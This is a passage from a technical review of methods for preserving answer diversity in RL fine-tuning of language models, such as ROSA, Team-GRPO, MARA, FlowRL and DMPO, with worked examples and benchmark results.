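When some tastes are more common than others, the best policy depends on the number of samples. With a 60/40 split and two samples, the best policy tells the two jokes 60% and 40% of the time. With eight samples, the mix is close to 51/49. If three tastes have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the best mix is 67%, 33% and 0% with two samples, and 41%, 35% and 24% with eight. But large sets can slow training, because when two samples satisfy the same function, neither gets any reward for it. For m equally common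 functions, the paper suggests using fewer than 2m samples.

### Is variety a rational response to uncertainty?

The ROSA paper argues that a policy should vary its answers because the right reward function is uncertain. A prompt may not fully specify what the user wants, or the reward model may be only an approximation. If the user's wishes were known exactly, the policy could just give the answer that met them.

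The argument also depends on the user receiving several answers and benefiting from the best one. Someone who asks for one joke doesn't benefit from a second sample, and always telling the more popular joke pleases more of these users than telling a mix. Uncertainty about rewards alone doesn't favor variety, and the paper states that ROSA needs both the distribution over rewards and a score for the whole set.

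The same paper criticizes diversity bonuses for ranking imperfect policies badly. Suppose answers A and B are both good and C is worthless. One policy gives A 99% of the time and C otherwise, and another splits evenly between A and C. DARLING multiplies quality by the chance that another sample differs, so it scores the first policy 0.01 and the second 0.25, and training could favor the policy that is wrong half the time. ROSA uses a separate reward function for each good answer and, with four samples, scores the two policies 0.50 and 0.47. Both methods give the best policy, an even mix of A and B, their highest score, but training has to pass through imperfect policies before reaching it.

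In exchange, ROSA needs more information than a bonus does. A bonus needs a test for whether two answers differ, whereas ROSA needs a set of reward functions whose scores differ in the right ways. If every function gives the same ten cities equally high scores, ROSA rewards naming one of them as much as naming all ten. For chat, the functions could come from reward models for different groups of users, or from tastes sampled with a method like VPL. Adding a constant to one model's scores wouldn't matter, because it cancels in the leave-one-out credit, but doubling their scale would double that model's influence.

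All the language model experiments used mathematics. In the main test of variety, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters trained on competition-style problems with four reward functions. Each function gave a reward of 1 only if the answer was correct and the solution's length fell in its range. The four ranges went from under 400 characters to more than 4,000. Ordinary training produced mostly solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA's policy covered all four ranges with no loss in overall pass@k.

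The reward functions favored length and correctness, and the trained policy produced both, but the extra length was not always useful. When asked to simplify (1 + 2i)6 − 3i, the policy gave one solution of 196 characters and another of 4,245. The longer one repeats the calculation several times between recaps of why complex numbers matter.

Another experiment tested ROSA with errors in the reward. Eight judges scored each solution, but only six, three or one of them had the right answer, depending on the case. ROSA performed better with the faulty judges than ordinary training or pessimistic rules such as taking the lowest score. Neither experiment tested whether ROSA gives more varied chat answers or stories.

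### When the group average cancels the credit

Many methods calculate a reward that depends on the whole group of answers and then pass it to GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this changes what the policy learns. An answer that differs from the others raises their novelty credit as well as its own. Raising the others' credit increases the average that GRPO subtracts, which lowers the answer's own final score.

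With two samples, GRPO cancels the reward for variety completely. Suppose two jokes each have a quality of 0.8, and the reward is quality × (1 + 2 × distance). If the jokes are entirely different, both earn 2.4, and if they are copies, both earn 0.8. GRPO subtracts the average, which leaves zero in either case, so it doesn't favor different jokes over copies. When a bonus for pairwise differences is added to quality, GRPO preserves none of the bonus's intended weight with two samples, a third with four and three-sevenths with eight. With more than two samples, a developer can correct for this by raising the weight. If the reward instead multiplies quality by novelty, no weight corrects it exactly.

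The remedy, Team-GRPO, is a form of leave-one-out credit:

advantage = K × (average reward of the group − average reward of the group without the answer)

K is the number of samples. With a lone joke's distance set to zero, each of the two jokes gets 3.2 if they differ and 0 if they are copies. In practice, Gao and colleagues use a less noisy baseline for groups of two. Rewards built from pairwise distances need no extra model calls, because leaving out an answer only means deleting its row and column from the distance table.

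The difference also affects how closely a policy can match a range of opinions. Suppose the goal is to give two answers 60% and 40% of the time, and the reward penalizes answers that match other samples too often. By Gao and colleagues' formula, GRPO settles at a 100/0 split with two samples, 80/20 with four and 73/27 with eight, while Team-GRPO settles at 60/40 in every case. They tested this by training a model to reproduce the spread of a given country's answers to survey questions. With two samples, the squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 with GRPO, and fell to 0.08 with Team-GRPO.

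*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by adding its leave-one-out credit after GRPO has subtracted the average reward. It computes each answer's average similarity m to the others and scores the set by the average of −log(1 + m). If two of three answers are copies and the third is unrelated, each copy gets a credit of −0.27 and the third gets +0.42. When all the answers are correct, GRPO's own advantages are zero, but this credit still favors the unusual one. The credit doesn't depend on quality, though, so an unusual wrong answer earns it too.

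With a 7-billion-parameter model, SetPO raised GRPO's average accuracy (pass@1) over six mathematics test sets from 47.2% to 52.8%. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, the number of problems with at least two different correct solutions rose from 351 to 415 when training used seven samples.

Gao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on open-ended prompts. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on chat prompts without a KL penalty, using a reward that multiplies quality by embedding distance, and then tested it on 400 NoveltyBench prompts. The figures are averages over three runs, and the last column shows the quality of a single answer on the benchmark's scale of 1 to 10.

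| Training | Distinct | Utility | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, two samples | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, two samples | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, eight samples | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, eight samples | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

With the same reward, GRPO reduced the variety of the model's answers, while Team-GRPO increased it slightly. Asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. Team-GRPO's single-answer quality was lower than GRPO's by 0.53 points with two samples and 0.37 with eight, but both Team-GRPO models scored well above the untrained one. With two samples, increasing the weight on diversity made GRPO lose even more variety, because it magnified the differences in quality between the most varied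 pairs.

The reward model and the benchmark's scorer come from the same family, so they may share biases. Gao and colleagues therefore used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to group and score the answers to 100 of the prompts. Team-GRPO still led GRPO by 2.09 different answers with two samples and by 1.34 with eight.

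## Capping, thresholding and calibrating the score

Novelty credit and set-level scores reward the policy for variety. Another approach is to stop rewarding extra quality once an answer is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called choosing a good-enough option "satisficing". *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes a satisficing agent as one that stops searching at the first option above a certain level, called its aspiration. For someone choosing a film to watch tonight, any of fifty might be good enough.

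Requiring answers to be "good enough" on average has a different effect from requiring every answer to be good enough. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models a satisficing person as someone whose choices fall short of the best possible reward by a fixed amount on average. Under that condition, the most random policy gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of a multiple of its reward. This is the standard optimal policy with a uniform reference policy, so the top answer can still dominate. If every answer has to meet a threshold instead, the most random policy gives equal probability to all the answers that meet it.

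*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a requirement of the first kind while a model generates text, without retraining it. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, subject to minimum average scores on others, such as harmlessness. Once an average score exceeds its minimum, that score's weight in the policy formula drops to zero, so it no longer affects the choice of answer. But the main reward keeps its full weight, so small differences in helpfulness can narrow the range of answers as much as before.

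### Flattening the top of the scale

A saturating reward is a transformed score that stops growing, or nearly stops, once a response is good enough. Common choices are the sigmoid σ(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r)), which ranges from 0 to 1, its logarithm log σ(r), and tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. MoDA uses tanh in its quality term. A hard threshold gives 1 to every response that scores above it and 0 to the rest.

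Suppose two good answers have raw scores of 4 and 2, a bad answer has −2, and the reference policy makes all three equally likely. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy has these odds:

| Reward | Score 4 against score 2 | Score 2 against score −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 5 × 10^8 to 1 | 2 × 10^17 to 1 |
| Sigmoid | 2.75 to 1 | 2,000 to 1 |
| Log-sigmoid | 3.0 to 1 | 5 × 10^8 to 1 |
| Tanh | 1.4 to 1 | 2 × 10^8 to 1 |
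| Threshold at 1 | 1 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |

With all four transforms, the model still produces both good answers and almost never produces the bad one. The log-sigmoid is almost a straight line for low scores, so it still separates bad answers from terrible ones. The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so it treats scores of −2 and −4 as nearly equal.

The smooth transforms only shrink the gap, and a smaller β can undo that. At β = 0.01, the sigmoid's ratio of 2.75 to 1 becomes about 25,000 to 1. Only the hard threshold, or a cap that replaces every score above some level with that level, keeps the two good answers equal at every β. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can also widen small gaps again. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generation, reports that removing this division is useful.

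All of these transforms also need a meaningful zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. If every score for the prompt were 3 points lower, the two good answers would score 1 and −1, and the sigmoid would favor the better one by about 100 to 1. If every score were 10 points higher, the sigmoid would give all three answers nearly the same value.

### Transforms built against reward hacking

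Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solve the zero-point problem by comparing each response with a reference response to the same prompt. They call a response good if people would prefer it to that reference. Their target policy multiplies each response's reference probability by its chance of being good, raised to the power 1/β. Since the optimal policy is always reference probability times exp(reward/β), the reward that produces this target is

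reward = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reference response's score. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set r_ref at the 85th percentile of scores from the starting model, estimated from 64 responses per prompt. For harmlessness, they use the score of a stock refusal.

In their example, one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, raw scores make the second response 10 times as likely as the first, while transformed scores make it 1.01 times as likely. At β = 0.1, raw scores would make it about 11 billion times as likely, and transformed scores 1.09 times. A reward model is unlikely to distinguish 99% from 99.9% reliably, so most of the preference produced by raw scores would come from noise.

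Fu, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) that a reward should also have a lower limit, which the log-sigmoid lacks. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), averages σ(r − r_ref) over one or more reference responses from the starting model. This average is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new response to a reference response. It rises fastest when r − r_ref is near zero, as it is when training starts, and levels off as the policy improves.

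They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO. The AlpacaEval win rates are measured against the starting model and corrected for length. MT-Bench rates chat answers out of 10.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Rescaled to the range seen so far | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
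| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

Training on the raw score badly degraded the model. One policy trained this way responded to a request for presentation slides about chip design in aerospace with a meaningless string of technical and cosmic phrases. PAR prevented this, but Fu and colleagues say it did little for the best checkpoint's win rate and mainly made the choice of when to stop training matter less. PAR's effect was also smaller under GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model ended with a win rate near 62% with PAR and 52% without it, while Qwen3-4B did slightly better without PAR (84% against 81%).

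Fu and colleagues report rewards, win rates, benchmark scores and lengths, but no measure of diversity. In their main comparisons, Wang and colleagues plot win rates against KL distance from the starting model, which doesn't show how many different answers a policy gives. Neither set of results supports the claim that smooth saturation preserves variety.

This is also open to doubt because Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient (β) of 0.005. With that β and a reference score of 0, the odds of the answer scoring 4 over the one scoring 2 would be about 600 million to 1 under PAR's optimal policy, roughly the same ratio as the raw scores give at β = 0.1.

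### Making score gaps match real preferences

A reward model is calibrated if its score gaps predict how often people prefer one answer to the other. If the gap is 2, people should choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the gap should have been 0.41, and at β = 0.1 this error raises the odds in favor of that answer from 58 to 1 to half a billion to 1.

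Fu and colleagues compared the preferences predicted from reward scores with the verdicts of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. The predicted preference for a new response over an old one tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8, then tracked it less closely. Against a reference scoring 0, raw scores of 2 and 4 correspond to predictions of 0.88 and 0.98, which are both in the unreliable range. This is a reason to flatten the top of the scale even if quality is the only goal.

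Part of the problem is how reward model training handles near-ties. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the loss for one recorded choice as log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. If a labeler saw no difference but had to pick one answer, training still pushes the scores apart as it would for a real preference. Opposite picks by other labelers would cancel this effect, but many datasets have only one choice per pair.

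Recording the pair as a tie fixes this. The loss becomes the average of the losses for the two possible choices, which is smallest when the gap is zero. With several labels per pair, the same method works for any split. A 60/40 vote, for example, puts the minimum at a gap of 0.41. In the extreme case where two answers are identical, Hu and colleagues set the preference to one half. PPR-GDE, from Cao and colleagues, has a similar effect when it skips pairs with conflicting verdicts.

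Calibration alone doesn't prevent collapse, because a small β still magnifies the gaps between accurate scores. Even β = 1 can distort a reference policy that already matches people's tastes. Suppose the reference policy tells a dry joke 60% of the time and a silly one 40%, and labelers prefer the dry joke 60% of the time. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by the labelers' odds raised to the power 1/β, so it tells the dry joke 69% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1.

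Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this for a family of training losses that includes DPO. Under fairly mild assumptions, if such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference model was poor, it makes the policy worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. As regularization toward the reference policy weakens, a policy trained with their proposed losses can approach the full distribution of preferences, whereas DPO-style training moves the policy toward the single most popular answer.

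### What a pass-or-fail reward does to the policy

A hard threshold would not change the 60/40 mix of jokes, because both jokes pass. Two good answers with reference odds of 9 to 1 would also stay at 9 to 1.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes rewards of 1 and 0. Without a KL penalty, every policy that gives only good answers earns the maximum reward, whether it uses all of them or repeats one. The penalty breaks this tie, and as its weight β shrinks, the optimal policy approaches the filtered model, which is the reference policy with the bad answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion.

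A binary reward also makes β easy to interpret. If the reference policy gives good answers a share A of the time and the developer wants a share μ, then

β = 1 / [log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A)]

If 10% of the reference policy's answers are good, reaching 90% takes a penalty weight β of 0.23. If 50% are good, reaching 90% takes a β of 0.45, and reaching 99% takes a β of 0.22. In theory, then, a pass-or-fail reward can remove nearly all the bad answers even with a penalty hundreds of times stronger than the common setting of 0.001.

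Using a smaller β than necessary is risky because real training can't always reach the filtered model. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for a problem with three good answers. One gives good answers 93% of the time, in the same proportions as the reference model. The other gives good answers 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one of them. Its success rate is 5 points higher, but its KL is also about 0.78 higher, and the objective subtracts β times the KL. The nearly collapsed policy therefore scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064.

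A toy experiment shows the same pressure during training. The model writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and earns a reward if the first and last match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. Each choice depends only on the previous symbol, so the model has no access to the first symbol when it writes the last. The easiest way to earn the reward is to repeat a symbol.

| β | Most likely outputs after training |
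|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 18 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model would put about 49% of its probability on the six good sequences that the trained policy drops. Dymetman points out that the same restricted model can get much closer to the filtered model than the trained policy does, but the version that covers the filtered model best by forward KL is right only 39% of the time, barely above the starting model's 35%. Variety and correctness therefore conflict in this example, and the trained policy's collapse is not simply a failure to find a better option.

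A language model can represent far more than this toy model, but Dymetman found that the collapse also occurred at low β when the toy model could see both earlier symbols. Early training pushed so hard toward correct answers that the policy became stuck near a single one. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

Training can favor one good answer over another even when both earn the same reward. For example, a policy might give one good answer 45% of the time, another 5%, and bad answers otherwise. In the simplest kind of policy, which stores one adjustable number (a logit) per answer, each update changes a logit in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. Both good answers have the same advantage, so the common one's logit rises nine times as fast. The KL penalty would eventually pull the odds between them back, but with a small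 β the policy may never reach that point. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) also analyzes collapse under right-or-wrong rewards and derives a modified reward to counter it.

### MARA evens out the good answers

For the two good answers with reference odds of 9 to 1, a bonus for the rarer one can cancel the imbalance. By the log-ratio identity, the bonus must be β × ln 9, or about 0.22 at β = 0.1. This is the idea behind Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the method from GX-Chen and colleagues. For a batch of sampled answers, MARA works as follows:

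1. Set a threshold τ for a good answer.
2. Among the answers that reach it, choose as the anchor z the one with the highest reference probability.
3. Replace the reward of every answer y that reaches τ with R(z) + β × [log p(z) − log p(y)], where R(z) is the anchor's reward and p the reference probability.
4. Leave all other rewards unchanged and train as usual with the KL penalty.

In the optimal policy, the reference probability of each good answer cancels out, so they all end up as likely as the anchor. The method needs no test for whether two answers are the same. It also ignores how far above the threshold an answer scores. If the common answer scores 2 and the rare one 4, the common one is the anchor and the rare one's reward falls from 4 to 2.22. If the scores are swapped, the rare answer's reward rises from 2 to 4.22.

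GX-Chen and colleagues assume that a developer can set a constant threshold when the range of rewards is known. When it isn't, they use an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. This follows satisficing less closely, because a percentile passes about the same share of answers in every batch, even if all of them are excellent or all are poor.

On the toy task of outputting 1 or 2, nearly all ordinary runs collapsed, but many MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often. In the more relevant test, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on chat prompts and evaluated on NoveltyBench's creative questions. MARA replaced the rewards in RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses.

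| Training | Distinct | N-gram diversity | Embedding diversity | Held-out reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, ordinary KL | 4.14 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

With forward KL, MARA gave more distinct answers than GRPO or the untrained model, and a reward model not used in training scored them higher. GX-Chen and colleagues summarize this as more diversity with no loss in quality. The standard errors are about 0.25 for Distinct and 0.1 for the held-out reward, so the gains over RLOO are about twice their own standard errors, but the gain in Distinct with ordinary KL could easily be chance. The derivation of equal probabilities covers only ordinary KL, so it doesn't explain why the forward version did better. Embedding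 diversity stayed at or below GRPO's level, so MARA recovered none of the loss.

Results on molecules are similar. In one drug-design task with a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 6,834 different molecules scoring at least 0.80, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. But a count of structurally dissimilar molecules was lower for MARA, at 59 compared with 67. On a second task, both counts were about the same for the two methods.

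This fits how MARA works, because MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual outputs, not ideas. If one joke has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has only one, the target policy produces the first joke 1,000 times as often. As the formula is written, longer texts also usually get a larger bonus, because a text's reference probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so tends to fall with length.

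### What a flat reward gives up

If the scores of 2 and 4 in the example are calibrated, 88% of people would choose the higher-scoring answer. A policy that gives both answers equally often gives those people the answer they like less half the time. Flattening a gap does little harm only if the gap is small or the reward model can't be trusted at that level.

If every response in a GRPO group passes the threshold, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. This protects the existing variety for that prompt, but it wastes the computation and stops further improvement. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) studies such groups. Replacing identical rewards with finer scores from a reward model raised Qwen3-4B's average benchmark score from 38.7 to 40.2, while adding informative failures to the group raised it to 41.2. Sampling at a higher temperature produced a small gain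 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a small loss for the larger one. Finer scores bring back the reward gaps among good answers, but adding failures provides a training signal without ranking those answers against each other.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the shape of the transform. Here is MARA's optimal policy at β = 0.01 for the request for a film, where the comedy scores 0.8, the thriller 0.9 and the off-topic reply 0:

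| Threshold | Comedy | Thriller | Off-topic reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.01% | 99.99% | about 0% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 50% | about 0% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

With a threshold of 0.85, only the thriller passes. It becomes its own anchor, so no reward changes and the policy collapses as it would without MARA. With a threshold of 0, the off-topic reply also passes and becomes as common as the films.

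Smooth transforms have a milder version of this problem. Fu and colleagues tried a steep sigmoid centered 3 points above the starting model's typical score. Few early responses scored near the steep part, so the policy improved slowly at first, and reward hacking followed later in training. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* recommends choosing thresholds by checking which responses pass them. On one set of prompts, with scores on a scale from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged more than 90% of responses scoring at least −12 to be harmless. Whether the remaining few percent are acceptable depends on the use.

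When the reward model wrongly passes bad answers, they do more damage under MARA than under a plain threshold. MARA's target makes rare passing answers as likely as common ones, which brings back rare good answers but also raises bad ones that the reference policy would have kept rare. Suppose a prompt has 20 good jokes and 1,000 bad ones, each bad joke is a thousandth as likely as each good one under the reference policy, and the reward model wrongly passes 2% of the bad jokes. With a plain threshold, the 20 misjudged jokes keep their low reference odds and make up about 0.1% of the policy's passing answers. MARA's target gives all 40 passing jokes the same probability, so half of them would be bad. Training may stop long before the policy reaches that target, since the policy has to sample a bad joke before training can reinforce it.

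## Sampling answers in proportion to their reward

Thresholds such as MARA's flatten the rewards of good answers. Reward-proportional sampling keeps the rewards unchanged and instead changes training's target distribution, so that an answer with half the reward of another appears half as often. Two answers with nearly equal rewards therefore appear about equally often.

Papers on this idea tend to use "proportional" for one of three target distributions. The first makes an answer's probability proportional to its reward. The second makes it proportional to exp(reward/β). The third makes it proportional to exp(reward/β) times the answer's probability under the reference model. This third target gives the same optimal policy as ordinary training with a KL penalty.

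Suppose two answers have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and the reference policy gives the better one only 10% of the time. The table shows the better answer's share under each target.

| Probability proportional to | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 52.6% | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| exp(reward/β) | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| Reference probability × exp(reward/β) | 10.9% | 23.2% | 99.96% |

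Only the first target keeps both answers for every value of β. The other two can collapse just as ordinary training does, and the third also carries over the reference policy's bias.

### Probability as a flow

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, build objects step by step and aim to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. The method treats probability like water flowing through a network of pipes. The flow into each intermediate point equals the flow out, and the amount that leaves at each finished object equals that object's reward.

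Suppose one opening line leads to two jokes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and another leads to a single joke with a reward of 0.6. The total flow is 2.5, of which 1.9 goes through the first opening. The policy should therefore choose that opening 76% of the time and then split its choices between the two jokes 53% to 47%. Overall, it produces the three jokes 40%, 36% and 24% of the time. Text is a simple case because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text, and *GDPO* (Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim, 2024) uses this to simplify its training objective.

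A common way to train a GFlowNet is the trajectory-balance loss. For a finished answer y with target weight R(y), the loss is

loss = [log Z + log π(y) − log R(y)]²

Here π(y) is the policy's probability of the answer and Z is the sum of all the target weights. The loss is zero for every answer only when π(y) = R(y)/Z. For the two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, Z is 1.9. If the policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the terms in brackets are +0.54 and −1.56. The positive term means the first answer is too common, and the negative term means the second is too rare.

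### FlowRL and its normalizer

Summing the weights of every possible text is infeasible, so *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network, the learned normalizer, to estimate log Z from the prompt. The paper first defines the target as exp(b × reward), where b plays the role of 1/β. The version used in training multiplies this by the reference probability, which makes it the third target in the table. Before a further adjustment for length, FlowRL therefore has the same optimal policy as ordinary KL-regularized training, and answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds. Any gain in variety has to come from the strength of the regularization or from the way training approaches the target.

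The adjustment for length divides each answer's log-probabilities by its number of tokens, because the loss otherwise becomes unstable on long solutions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, show that this multiplies b by the answer's length when all answers are equally long. FlowRL uses b = 15, so b is effectively 15,000 for answers of 1,000 tokens. If two such answers differ in reward by 0.001 after FlowRL rescales rewards within the group, the odds of sampling the higher-reward answer over the other would be multiplied by exp(15), or about 3 million. Correct answers have no such gaps under right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics, but answers scored by a chat reward model usually do.

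The adjustment also changes the relative probabilities of equally good answers when their lengths differ. If b × reward exceeds log Z by 0.001, the target multiplies a 500-token answer's reference probability by 1.6 and a 1,000-token answer's by 2.7.

The learned normalizer contributes little. When Liu and colleagues replaced its output with random noise, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for ordinary FlowRL. This is probably because an error in log Z adds the same amount to the bracketed term of every answer to a prompt, and the effects on the gradient cancel out over many fresh samples, apart from the effect of the length adjustment. What remains is mostly noise, and FlowRL's gradient was very noisy, with a size above one million on 55 of 421 training steps.

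GFlowRL drops the network. For each answer in a group, it calculates the value of log Z that would make the loss zero, then uses the average of these values. It limits the influence of answers whose bracketed term is very large. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Diversity is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how much the solutions differ.

| Training | Average mathematics accuracy | Diversity rating |
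|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32.0% | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 2.64 |
| FlowRL, random noise for log Z | 36.2% | not reported |
| GFlowRL without the limit | 37.0% | not reported |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 3.93 |

Most of GFlowRL's lead over FlowRL disappears without the limit on large terms, so the better estimate of log Z explains only a small part of that lead.

Zhu and colleagues report a larger gain with a 32-billion-parameter model, where FlowRL scored 48.4% and GRPO 38.3%. But on one competition, AMC 2023, FlowRL scored below GRPO at both model sizes, by ten points with the smaller model. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, FlowRL reached a pass@16 of 56.3%, compared with 52.3% for GRPO.

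### Dividing the reward by how common an answer is

Inverse probability scaling aims for the first target, with no exponential. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it:

scaled reward = reward / probability of the outcome

If the policy gives answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 at rates of 90% and 10%, their scaled rewards (reward divided by probability) are 1.1 and 9.0, so training strongly favors the second. At rates of 52.6% and 47.4%, both scaled rewards are 1.9, so training favors neither. Training settles when this ratio is the same for every outcome, so that probability is proportional to reward.

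Sinha and colleagues argue that ordinary training collapses because common outcomes receive larger updates. They say this happens even when all rewards are equal, but every advantage is then zero, so their equation predicts no average drift. The equation does predict the drift already described for pass-or-fail rewards while bad answers remain. A KL penalty opposes that drift, though, so not every regularized objective has to lead to collapse.

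In practice, the method estimates an outcome's probability from its share of the sampled group, and sets a minimum for this estimate so that a single rare sample can't dominate the update. The best run on one reasoning task used groups of 16 and a minimum of 0.2, so an outcome that appeared once had its reward multiplied by 5 instead of 16. However, if a policy tells twenty jokes about 5% of the time each, the minimum gives nearly all of them the same multiplier, so the method can do little to balance them against one another.

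The method also passes its scaled rewards to GRPO, which subtracts the group average. In a group of two samples with equal rewards, both therefore get an advantage of zero, whether they are different answers or copies of the same one. Gao and colleagues found this problem with group-dependent rewards. On the reasoning task, the method recovered only 17.6% of the valid answers with groups of four, compared with 43.9% in the best run.

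For drug-like molecules, inverse probability scaling found 7,371 different molecules above a score of 0.80, while the standard method found 5,695.

### Density in place of exact counts

Two stories almost never match word for word, so counting exact repeats would treat every story as equally rare. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) instead computes an embedding for each outcome, adds up that outcome's similarity to every member of the group, including itself, and divides the reward by this sum.

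If three samples are near-copies with rewards of 0.9 and a fourth is unrelated with a reward of 0.8, the sums are about 3, 3, 3 and 1. Dividing each reward by its sum gives about 0.3 for each copy and 0.8 for the fourth. With enough samples and a suitable definition of "near", the policy's density in embedding space becomes nearly proportional to reward. A kind of answer that covers a large region of that space therefore gets more probability than an equally good kind that covers a small one.

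In a toy navigation task with four equally good destinations, GRPO always went to the same one. The density method went to each between 23.6% and 25.8% of the time, a more even split than a GFlowNet's 18.7% to 31.8%.

Shekhawat and colleagues also trained small language models to rewrite prompts for an image generator. The table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B on one set of prompts. The Vendi score is the effective number of different images or rewritten prompts, and alignment measures how well an image matches the original prompt.

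| Reward and training | Vendi score, images | Vendi score, prompts | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment only, GRPO | 9.5 | 1.6 | 0.26 |
| Alignment only, density method | 20.1 | 2.4 | 0.22 |
| Alignment and appearance, GRPO | 8.8 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Alignment and appearance, density method | 13.0 | 1.4 | 0.24 |

The first reward is 1 for any alignment above 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so the policy earned no extra reward for keeping alignment at 0.26. The rewritten prompts also remained fairly similar. The images vary more partly because the generator starts from random noise, which gave a Vendi score of 8.6 even without rewriting.

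### Can FlowRL still collapse?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL remains prone to collapse because it minimizes the reverse KL divergence, KL(policy ‖ target). Zhu and colleagues chose reverse KL for FlowRL because they could sample from the policy during training but not from the target.

Reverse KL and forward KL are both zero only when the policy matches the target, so the choice between them doesn't change the ideal result, but it matters when training falls short of it. Reverse KL adds little penalty for losing an answer that is already rare. For example, suppose the target is an even split between two jokes. If the second joke's share falls from 1% to one in a million, reverse KL rises only from 0.64 to 0.69, while forward KL rises from 1.6 to 6.2.

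Li, Li and colleagues propose DMPO (Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization), which approximates forward KL within each group of samples. It turns the group's rewards into target shares proportional to exp(reward/α), with temperature α. Rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 at α = 1 give shares of 31%, 28%, 28% and 12%. DMPO compares these target shares with shares based on the policy's own probabilities and adds the squared differences to the GRPO loss. The GRPO term still makes the worst answer less likely.

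DMPO has two limitations. Its target includes only answers sampled in the group, so the method can't bring back a joke that the policy no longer generates. It also computes the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token, so the paper's statement that the policy would sample in proportion to exp(reward/α) holds only for those averages, not for the probabilities of full answers. For two 100-token answers whose rewards differ by 0.1, a perfect match at α = 1 makes the higher-reward answer exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as the other.

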